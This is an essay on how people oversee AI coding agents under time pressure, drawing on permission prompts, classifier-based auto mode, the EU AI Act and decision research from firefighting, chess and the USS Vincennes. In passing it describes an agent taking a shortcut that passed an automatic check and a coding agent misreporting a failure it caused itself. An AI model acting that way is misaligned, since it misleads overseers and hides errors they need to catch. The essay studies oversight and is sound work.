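# Human oversight of AI agents under time pressure: what experts can check in seconds, and how to design and train for it

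## What is an overseer of an AI agent asked to decide, and how quickly?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal a person gave it. The overseer is the person who can approve, refuse, stop or correct what the agent does. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the work finished. Software developers took up agents early, and much of the evidence on oversight comes from them. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 31% of developers in the 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow reported using agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

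A person who gives an agent a task also lets it choose the steps. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, call this delegating discretion as well as action. This leaves the overseer to judge whether any given step would do harm and whether it belongs to the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that a step can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A command may be harmless but unrelated to the request, or it may fit the request but wipe out a week's work.

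### One task, four moments

Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop finds that customers receive every order confirmation twice. She gives the bug to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. She can judge its work at four moments, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) calls a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. The paper identified them through interviews with 17 developers, most of them at a single large technology company.

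Before the agent starts, the developer can write rules that let it use some tools freely, make it ask before using others, and block some outright. She might, for example, block all access to the live customer database. A blocking rule holds in every mode of the product, according to Anthropic's manual page *Permission modes*. She is under no time pressure at this point and can spend ten minutes on the rules, but she has to guess what the agent will try.

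In plan mode, the agent next reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes an outline of its plan without editing the source code. Suppose the outline has four steps: find the code that sends the message, remove the duplicate call, add a test, and clear the queue of messages waiting to go out. In plan approval, the overseer is asked to accept or reject this outline before work begins. She can accept it and let the agent work alone, accept it but review each edit by hand, or send it back with changes. Her choice also affects how many requests she will have to answer later.

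While the agent works, she can approve or interrupt single actions. In Manual mode, Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and it shows a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. The developer sees the edit, then the test run, then a command that empties the message queue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research papers and commercial products, counts runtime approval as the only kind of safeguard that pauses the agent for a human decision. (The survey puts plan approval under the same heading, since the agent waits there too.)

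In August 2026 Anthropic started to make auto mode, rather than manual mode, the default in Claude Code. Interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the product returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The developer's own rules can still force a prompt, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Auto mode therefore removes most routine questions, and many of the questions that still reach the overseer are hard.

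Last, she reviews the result. She reads the diff, a list of the changed lines, runs the tests and perhaps places a trial order. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a faulty method can produce a good result. In a case from Passi and Singh, biologists had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the values for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when it went back over the procedure. Review at the end also comes too late for some errors, such as emptying the wrong queue, because the messages may already be gone.

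### What analytic review would involve

Analytic review means deliberately gathering evidence, comparing alternatives and weighing them against criteria. To review the command that empties the queue this way, the developer would first find out which server it points at. She would list the waiting messages and check whether they are all duplicates or include password resets and receipts that nobody has received yet. She would look for a backup she could restore them from. Then she would think of a narrower command, such as one that deletes only the second copy of each message, and compare the two for risk and effort. Someone who knows the system well might do all this in five minutes, but answering the prompt takes one keystroke.

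Rules on oversight tend to presuppose the five minutes. The best-known is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers only what the Act classes as high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver such a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

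- understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the operation, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

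The overseer must properly understand the system, correctly interpret its output and decide what to do in each particular situation. This is analytic work, and the article gives no figure for how long any of it may take. The article requires more for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces): two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

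The Act's drafters did, however, consider more than the patient analyst. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The clause on automation bias covers overseers' tendency to defer to the system instead of thinking for themselves. A stop button lets an overseer who notices that something is wrong act before working out what it is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page reproduces a passage of the Act's preamble that calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Such constraints belong to the first of the four moments, when there is no time pressure.

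Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under it only if their design changes significantly, or if public authorities are meant to use them, in which case the deadline is August 2030. Companies already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Most technical standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A coding agent falls under Article 14 only where the Act classes the system as high-risk, so the article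 may never legally apply to the developer with the duplicate messages. Researchers who write about agents still cite it. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that governance frameworks of this sort assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

Critics of current oversight often want overseers to do more analysis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. Drawing on psychology, they distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and they call the slow kind "necessary" for the critical analysis behind effective oversight. Several of their remedies are meant to prompt slow thinking. A reasoning probe shows the overseer a question at a high-stakes moment, such as what evidence would change their mind. Under pre-commitment, overseers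 record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Action gating requires explicit verification before any consequential step. But Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce. They propose having software check whatever needs no judgement, deciding in advance what the agent may do alone, and presenting related changes as one batch.

Passi and Singh also ask for both thorough and quick checking. They want users to scrutinise intermediate steps, assumptions, retrieved information and tool use as well as final outputs, which takes a lot of reading. Yet they ask builders for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act. Their example is a plot of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs alternate, so one line on the plot should rise as the other falls, and a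 biologist can see at a glance whether they do. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But a glance can miss some errors. The same biologist described how shifting every label by one video frame can leave the plot looking perfectly plausible.

### How much time there is

Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The company was arguing for replacing those prompts, so the upper end may be inflated. Analytic review of 100 prompts at five minutes each would take 500 minutes, which is more than a working day. The same prompts would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 5 minutes at 3 seconds each. Thirty seconds is perhaps enough to read a command and open one file. In three seconds, a person can tell whether a command is familiar, but can't do much else.

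Reading everything afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it takes too long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour just to read it.

People given too little time do not necessarily switch to a better method. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check the marks an AI system had given to 82 exam answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many checked the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a workshop exercise in grading, with no agent acting while they worked, but people answering permission prompts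 have similarly little time for each decision. Developers who regularly use agents seem to check some work more closely than the rest instead. In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, scrutiny varied with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences.

### Counting what the overseer catches

Whether deciding in 3 seconds is worse than deciding in 30 depends on how often the overseer makes two kinds of error, approving a bad action and stopping a harmless one. As an invented example, suppose an overseer answers 1,000 prompts over ten working days, and 20 of the actions are bad.

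| | Overseer stops it | Overseer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the overseer stops, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the overseer stops, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of actions shown that are bad, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate was similar in one arm of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where people stopped 142 of the 238 overreaching actions for which they saw a prompt.

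All three are necessary because any one alone can mislead. An overseer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, but no work gets done. The overseer in the table is right 943 times in 1,000, while one who approves everything without looking is right 980 times and catches nothing. When bad actions are rare, the share of correct answers is therefore almost no guide to safety. The base rate also affects how often a refusal is justified. In the table, about one stop in five is justified. If only 2 actions in 1,000 were bad, the same overseer, just as alert, would be right in about one stop out of 43.

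Cutting each check from 30 seconds to 3 saves the developer 45 minutes a day. The harm to her oversight depends on how much her catch rate falls and her false-alarm rate rises, which may vary with the kind of check.

People in some occupations have always had to decide in less than five minutes, and sometimes in less than 30 seconds. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real work, with little time, uncertain information and high stakes. Its researchers have studied firefighters, naval officers, nurses and chess players. In their best-known account, an expert recognises a situation as typical and thinks of one fitting action, without comparing several. If good decisions under pressure are made this way, an overseer with a few seconds might do well to work the same way, though she may have less to go on. A fire officer has seen many fires and is at the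 scene of this one, while the developer has a line of text that the agent produced, about a queue she may not have opened for months. She could check where the command points, what the queue holds, whether a copy exists and whether a narrower command would do. Which of these checks can she still make when time is short?

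## How do experienced people decide in under a minute?

Traditional decision research focused on the moment of choice, which *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) calls the decision event. In a decision event, one person surveys a known, fixed set of alternatives, weighs the likely consequences of each, and picks the best. This suited laboratory studies, which usually used novices with plenty of time. The US Army had tried to build training and decision aids on this research, with disappointing results, and in 1985 its research institute began funding studies of experienced people at work. The psychologist Gary Klein's small Ohio company received some of the money and chose to study fire commanders, who decide where crews and hoses go.

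### What the fire commanders reported

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience and at least 12 each. They asked the officers for incidents that had tested them as commanders, and collected 32 accounts, 29 of them about fires, two about rescues and one about a gas leak. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went back to the points where the officer could have done something else. They asked what he had seen, what other options he had considered and how long he had taken to decide. They analysed 156 of these decision points, about five per incident.

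Klein and his colleagues expected that commanders would have no time to consider many options and would compare just two. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but the commanders seldom reported comparing any options, and many did not feel they had made decisions at all. To establish that a commander had made a decision, the interviewers often had to ask what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they had to suggest the alternative themselves.

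| How the commander settled it | Decisions | Of these, in under a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 127 | 114 |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 5 |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 3 |
| Chose among options that someone else supplied | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 156 | 122 |

Commanders made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, many of them in under 30 seconds. Klein's later summaries give "more than 80%", which fits the share settled by recognition (81%) better than the share made in under a minute. Commanders compared options in just under 12% of the decisions. Even then the comparison was slight, and nobody scored options on several criteria. One commander had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He considered the remains of the staircase and a hand ladder, and chose the ladder because it was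 safer.

The commanders recalled a particular earlier fire in only three of the 127 cases. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered an earlier fire where a billboard had collapsed, and had the crowd moved back. Mostly the commanders had seen so many house fires that the memories had merged into a general idea of how one looks and behaves, which the study calls a prototype.

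Decisions were much slower at one fire, where a tank at an oil pumping station ruptured in midwinter and the oil burned in a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They argued over each move and took the third day off to plan. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they had brought in consultants who knew fires of that size and saw at once what to do. This fire supplied 22 of the 156 decisions, and only six of those 22 were made in under a minute. Without it, the share of decisions made that quickly rises to 87%. The officers who described the fire were veterans, but they had experience only with other kinds of fires, and without a prototype they had to reason like beginners.

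These times cover only the choice of an action. The interviewers left out the time the commander had already spent working out what was going on. Klein and colleagues conceded this in hindsight and added that understanding the situation often mattered most. A commander who picks a hose position in five seconds may have been watching the smoke for ten minutes. A developer who turns from her email to a permission prompt has not been watching anything, so she has to use her five seconds both to understand the situation and to decide.

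### The recognition-primed decision model

The team used these accounts to build the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an expert recognises a situation, which brings one fitting action to mind, and may test that action by imagining it before carrying it out. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997), a survey written for the Army, describes three forms of the process.

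In the simplest form, the expert matches the situation to a familiar kind and acts. Recognition supplies four things together:

- the cues that matter, a cue being a feature of the situation that a person can notice and that carries information about what is going on;
- expectancies, meaning what the person expects to happen next if they have understood the situation correctly;
- the goals that are reasonable to pursue;
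- a typical action.

A commander called to an apartment building went down to the basement and found a laundry chute on fire, with flames already spreading past the ceiling. The cue was fire in a vertical shaft, and he expected it to climb. The fire still looked containable, so his goal was to put it out. The typical action for a climbing fire is to hit it from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He did not consider evacuating the building or fighting the fire from the basement.

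The second form begins when the situation is unclear or something contradicts what the expert expected. The same commander went back outside and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building, which a fire confined to the chute would not explain. He pictured the fire climbing to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and running along the hall. This is mental simulation, imagining step by step how a situation came about or how an action would unfold. Experts use it to build a story that explains the cues, and if two stories fit, they keep the more plausible one. Because of the new story, the commander changed his goal from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he called for more crews.

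Sometimes an expert acts on the contradiction before having a story that explains it. In another incident, a firefighter leading a crew found what looked like the source of a fire at the back of a house and sprayed it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real source was in the basement beneath them. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and his colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's effect did not fit the usual pattern.

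In the third form, the expert understands the situation and has an action in mind but isn't sure it will work. He imagines carrying it out and repairs any flaws. If he can't repair them, he goes on to the next most typical action. One commander arrived at a highway overpass and found a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. The standard tool was a harness that fastens from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and the crew. He imagined fastening the harness from behind and saw that it would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same faults, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind with a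 single buckle, and he called for one. He had considered four options in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

Later studies found the same pattern in other occupations. By Klein's count, experienced tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners made between 50% and 95% of their decisions by recognition. Officers handling air-defence incidents on Navy cruisers compared options in less than 5% of their decisions. Klein also lists what the model leaves out, including teams, how people manage workload and attention, and how they compare options when they have to.

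### A test with chess players

The model assumes that the first option that comes to mind, the one people act on, is a good one. Interviews cannot check this. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested it in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, using a task where outsiders can judge the quality of each option. They showed 16 skilled players four difficult positions, asked them to think aloud while looking for a good move, and recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if the player finally chose another. Panels of grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, had analysed the games these positions came from and given points to the moves they thought playable.

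The grandmasters had given points to 20 of the 124 legal moves, or about one in six. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were among those 20, compared with about ten if the players had picked legal moves at random. A skilled player's first idea is therefore far better than chance, as the model requires. But the other 23 first moves, more than a third, earned no points. Those misses matter much more to someone who has to act at once than to a player who can keep thinking.

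### When to recognise and when to compare

Klein speculates that deciding by recognition suits situations where time is short, the person is experienced, conditions keep changing and the goals are ill-defined. He thinks comparing options suits people who have ample time and little experience. It also suits anyone who must justify the choice to others, settle a conflict between people with different priorities, find the best option instead of a workable one, or handle a lot of computation. His example of a decision suited to comparison is how the Denver police chose a new type of bullet. Nobody was in a hurry, the problem stayed the same while people studied it, and the answer had to satisfy both officers and citizens.

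An overseer of an AI agent partly fits both descriptions. She is short of time, which favours recognition, but she may have to explain afterwards why she approved a command, which favours comparison. She may also be new to the system, and Klein expects inexperienced people to do badly with formal comparison too, because the setting seldom allows it and they make mistakes in applying it. A better method won't make up for the missing experience, which is a reason to give beginners more time or fewer decisions.

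### Objections and replies

The fireground evidence is officers' memories of decisions that took seconds. Eleven of the 32 incidents were at least three years old. When an officer said he had decided "immediately", the researchers recorded the decision time as less than a minute. They did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Psychologists had also shown in the 1970s that people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, and an officer cannot report a comparison he was unaware of making.

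Klein and his colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. Their interviewers first looked for deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when the officer could describe none, so an officer eager to please would have reported more comparing. They asked what he had seen and thought at a given moment rather than simply asking why. Klein and his colleagues also presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Some of the later work that Klein cites relied less on memory, such as a study of videotapes of flight crews dealing with malfunctions in a simulator. These replies answer fairly well the charge that the interviewers led the officers, but they cannot rule out comparisons that nobody noticed.

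Another criticism is that the fireground study chose its experts by rank and years of service, and in some departments a superior picked the officers. Nobody measured whether they decided well, and the researchers noticed errors of judgement in some of the incidents. Ericsson, in *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance*, recalls that this way of finding experts came under growing criticism in the 1980s. Studies of physicians failed to show that the doctors whom colleagues named as the best were more accurate than undistinguished ones. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, though they note that not all researchers do. Klein answers that the tasks he studies have no agreed right answer, so the practice of experienced people has to serve as the standard. That may be true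 of fires, but a researcher who uses this standard cannot detect a bad habit that experienced people share.

Under the model, an action also only has to be workable, and in the overpass rescue a better one was available. A ladder belt fits a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, but the woman was slender and limp. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better. The usual defence of settling for a workable action is that the fire grows while the commander looks for the best one. Klein adds that when two options are so close that people struggle to choose, the choice usually matters little. This argument is weaker when the difference between the options is hidden. A command that deletes duplicate messages and one that deletes every message may differ by a few characters,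 and an overseer who struggles to tell them apart should not conclude that the choice matters little.

The most direct challenge to trusting the first idea comes from chess, where researchers can measure how much extra time improves a move. Moxley and others (2012) gave players five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud, and used a computer to grade the moves. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports that both strong and weaker players settled on better moves than the ones they first mentioned. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. If the first idea were nearly always good enough, strong players would have had little reason to change it so often.

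Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, point out a limit of that experiment. Players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with a position before they propose anything, so the first move they mention is not a snap judgement. The experiment may therefore understate how much extra time would help someone who would otherwise answer in seconds. The same doubt applies to Klein's own chess test.

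Vidulich and Tsang studied real games between 20 grandmasters who had played one another both at normal speed, with about three minutes a move, and in blitz chess, with about seven and a half seconds. A chess program scored how much worse each move was than the best one available, in units of about one pawn. The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 at normal speed to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. They conclude that deliberation is essential even at the highest level, and that treating expertise as mainly intuition is a mistake with harmful practical consequences.

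The same figures can also support Klein. The program found a better move in 20% of cases at normal speed and 27% in blitz, so grandmasters with seven and a half seconds a move still chose one the program could not improve on nearly three times out of four. Klein's model also includes deliberation, since experts build stories and test actions in their heads. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge this but object to the emphasis. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much of expert skill recognition and deliberation each explain, and the answer seems to depend on how hard the problem is. Researchers on expert performance have found that the ability to generate and rank several relevant options while sizing up a situation is associated with success. *Skill-based differences in option generation in a complex task* (2011), a study of police officers, contrasts this finding with models like Klein's.

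A result about ordinary chess players may be more troubling for oversight. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated an earlier experiment with 92 keen players, many with tournament ratings, who were weaker on average than the original ones. Each had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to calculate and choose. In the earlier study, the first move tended to be the best and later ones worse. Here, the experts who graded the moves found no significant difference between the first, second, third and fourth, and the players returned to their first move in only 37% of cases. Someone who has used coding agents for a year could easily be at the same stage, where first ideas are no more reliable than later ones, without knowing it.

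### Producing an action and judging one

The evidence that experts decide well in seconds comes from a different task than oversight. Fire commanders come up with an action themselves, while overseers judge an action proposed to them. Klein and his colleagues had a category for decisions in which the commander received options from outside and picked one, but none of the decisions they studied fell into it. A permission prompt is much closer to the laboratory tasks that naturalistic researchers had moved away from, in which a person chooses between fixed alternatives.

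A commander's first idea tends to be sound because it comes from his reading of the scene. An overseer reviewing an agent's proposal starts from the action and has to work back to a situation in which it makes sense, which is easy to imagine when the command is plausible. Suppose the developer with the duplicated order confirmations has already accepted a plan whose last step is to clear the message queue. She expects the command to empty the queue when it appears, but only because the agent's plan included it. From the match, she can conclude that the agent is following its plan, but she still doesn't know whether the queue also holds messages that customers need.

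Fire commanders sometimes have to assess other people's judgments, as they did in a few of the incidents. One commander had sent crews into a burning apartment, and they retreated because it was too dangerous. He accepted this without looking himself, confident that they would have gone on if they could. Another commander was slow to believe a captain who reported from a factory roof that the fire was out of hand. The two were not used to working together, and the captain had to climb down and repeat the report face to face. A third officer believed a superior's order was wrong and had to deliberate about whether to obey it. In the first two cases, much depended on how well the commander knew the people reporting to him. An overseer may know her agent's habits on familiar tasks, but she has much less to go on when it does something new.

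People can learn to judge quickly as well as act quickly, at least in chess. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 strong players, including some of the world's best, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked who stood better and by how much. Most answers followed within two and a half seconds. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error, a large share for such quick judgements. All the players did worse on crowded boards. They also did worse when one side was far ahead, though the scale may explain part of this, since a cautious answer near the middle is furthest off when the correct answer is at one end. Unlike the developer, these players could see everything relevant and had judged thousands of similar positions. They were also assessing positions rather than moves proposed by someone else.

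Parts of the model still apply. She knows the goal, since she set the task, and can often tell at once that a step has nothing to do with it. Cues and expectancies help her if she formed them from her own knowledge of the shop's software before reading the agent's explanation. She can also produce an answer of her own before judging the agent's, by asking what she would do next before she reads the command. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that overseers record their own view first has the same effect. If her own idea was to delete the second copy of each message, a command that empties the whole queue will look wrong within seconds. This works only if her first idea is good, and the results from the weaker chess players suggest that first ideas become reliable late in the development of skill.

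Mental simulation carries over most directly, because the reviewer can imagine what a command will do, no matter who wrote it. Its limits carry over too, because she can only draw on what she knows. If she wrongly believes that the queue holds only duplicates, she will picture the command deleting duplicates and approve it.

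## How do people test an action by imagining it, and where does this fail?

The developer who pictures a command deleting only duplicates has run a mental simulation from a false belief. Klein explains in *Sources of Power* that a mental simulation takes people and objects from a starting state through several changes. The person running it also needs a few causes that can produce those changes, and an order for them. She can check the result for trouble only after she has all of these, as the commander at the overpass did with the harness.

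*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021; Devorah Klein, not Gary) gives an example from the US Army. A helicopter commander was flying soldiers to a house to capture a man. Three minutes before arrival, he saw a wall around the house that had not been in his preflight pictures. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of room. But he knew that the soldiers had no ladders. From there, they would have to climb the wall or break through the gate, which would give the man time to react. If the commander had not known that they had no ladders, he could have imagined the standard landing just as vividly and seen nothing wrong with it.

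### Forward to a result, backward to a story

In an incident that Gary Klein's researchers studied, the crew of an American cruiser used mental simulation both to explain what they saw and to predict the result of an action. Iranian F-4 fighters kept circling near the ship, and the commander considered whether the pilots were preparing to attack or harassing him. He tried to imagine why a pilot planning an attack would fly this way, found no plausible explanation, and decided it was harassment. Another officer considered firing chaff, which distracts incoming missiles. When he imagined the result, he noticed that the cruiser lay between the fighters and the flagship it was defending. He rejected the idea because chaff might send a missile past the cruiser and into the flagship.

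A permission prompt mostly calls for forward simulation, because the overseer has to work out what the command will do. When the agent proposes something she did not expect, she also has to simulate backward to work out why it proposed that. Backward simulation is risky because several explanations can fit the same evidence. In the volume edited by Klein and colleagues, Pennington and Hastie propose that people in certain situations build a plausible explanation from the information they have, then make the decision that matches it. If the explanation is wrong, the decision will be wrong too, even if it follows logically.

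Klein lists coherence, applicability and completeness as things to look for in a mental simulation. An agent usually explains its requests, and language models write fluently, so the explanation will nearly always seem coherent. The overseer learns more by asking whether the explanation applies to her system and what it leaves out.

### How much a person can imagine at once

Klein estimates that people can imagine an action with at most about three moving parts and six steps. Two Minds Theory (2020), a psychology blog, defines a moving part as anything that can change in the starting state, the causes or the desired result. Klein appears to have drawn these figures from simulations that people described to him. The simulations were not very elaborate, which he attributed to working memory, the small amount that a person can keep in mind at one time. These descriptions are weaker evidence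 of a limit than an experiment that adds parts until people fail.

Experienced people get around the limit by treating a familiar sequence as a single step. A developer who releases the shop's software every week can imagine the release as one step, while a newcomer may have to imagine eight, which is too many. Klein also recommends writing the steps down or drawing them, but few people will do that at a permission prompt.

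The limit seems to be tighter for things that move at the same time. *The capacity limits of mental simulation* (2024) found that when people followed objects in imagination, their performance was closer to that of a model that moves one object after another than to that of a model that moves them all together. In follow-up experiments described in the Harvard Gazette (2025), people did slightly better with two balls that had moved in tandem before disappearing, but still far worse than people who could see both balls until impact. Extra motivation made no difference. The study concludes that people can probably imagine only one moving object at a time, although Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers, says that imagination "doesn't feel limited", since he can close his eyes and see a whole tower of blocks fall. The one-object limit is compatible with Klein's estimate, because his three parts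 can take turns in the course of a story, while the two balls had to move together.

People also simulate machines piece by piece rather than inspecting a complete mental picture, according to Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*. Hegarty adds that simulation can produce correct answers even when people lack correct knowledge they could put into words. Overseers probably can't rely on this with software, because nobody has watched a database rewrite a table the way most people have watched wheels and levers move.

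Psychologists also disagree about how often people simulate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a rival account in which people judge physical events by applying rules of thumb to visible features, without simulating them. If something similar happens with commands, an overseer who believes she has imagined the effects may only have reacted to a reassuring word such as "clean".

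### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a half-hour trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from an American diplomatic history association, the ship was in Iranian waters, pursuing gunboats. The cruiser's operators mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack.

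The story was coherent. The ship was already in a confrontation with Iranian forces, and an aircraft had taken off from Iran and did not answer repeated radio challenges. Crew members also reported that it was sending a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. But Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* describes data tapes that show an ordinary flight, with the plane holding a roughly constant course, climbing steadily and sending a civilian code throughout.

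The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it before Rear Admiral William Fogarty had finished the official inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) contradicted Crowe on several major points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts on those points. The table's first row compares the crew's reports with the data tapes, and the other rows compare Crowe's account with the inquiry's findings.

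| | First reports | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Military, associated with F-14s | Civilian |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Every error in the first column makes the plane look more like an attacking fighter. The radio silence was real, but it fitted an airliner as well as a fighter, since an airline crew might not have been listening or might not have realised the challenge was for them. Another American warship, the USS Sides, also tracked the plane. Its crew judged it non-hostile and turned to other matters only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

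Accounts differ on who or what was at fault. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* drew on leaked findings that cleared Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system. According to its Pentagon sources, overwrought sailors misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Captain Will Rogers III, who ordered the launch. But when Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the report, Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* also reports that both men denied negligence, said Iran bore heavy responsibility, and ruled out disciplinary action. Some later researchers have emphasised stress, and others the organisation around the crew.

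For oversight, it matters why the operators misread the data. Klein discusses expectancy bias, in which people see what they expect to see even when something else is there. If the operators read a climb as a dive because they expected an attack, more accurate data would not have helped much. But if the display made the numbers easy to confuse, a better display might have saved the plane. Both may have happened, and comparing reports with recordings cannot separate the two causes because it does not show what each operator noticed on the screen.

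The captain had a different problem, because he built his story from other people's reports. He could have reasoned carefully from them and still fired. An overseer who knows a system only through her agent's messages is in much the same position.

### Explaining the signs away

Klein uses the term *de minimus* explanation, borrowed from the sociologist Charles Perrow, for an explanation that makes contrary evidence look minor. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995), a talk to wildland firefighters, describes 25 poor decisions that Klein found in a database. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, accounting for 21 of the 25 in a fuller count. A few people lacked timely information. In the remaining cases, the person had all the information but explained away each clue and kept the mistaken belief.

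These figures probably understate how often people explain evidence away. *Decision Errors and Accidents* notes that Klein counted a decision as an error only if the person who made it later recognised it as wrong or would make it differently. The count therefore leaves out people who never came to doubt their explanations.

Inexperience can also make a false explanation more convincing. During a simulated flight, a flight engineer saw the oil pressure drop in one engine and reduced its power. This cut the flow of fuel, which helps cool the engine, so the temperature rose. He had learned about this link in training but forgotten it, so he took the heat as a second sign that the oil system was failing and shut the engine down. A coding agent can make a similar mistake if it breaks a test with its own edit and then reports the failure as further evidence of the original bug. An overseer who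 has not followed its earlier steps will find that report persuasive.

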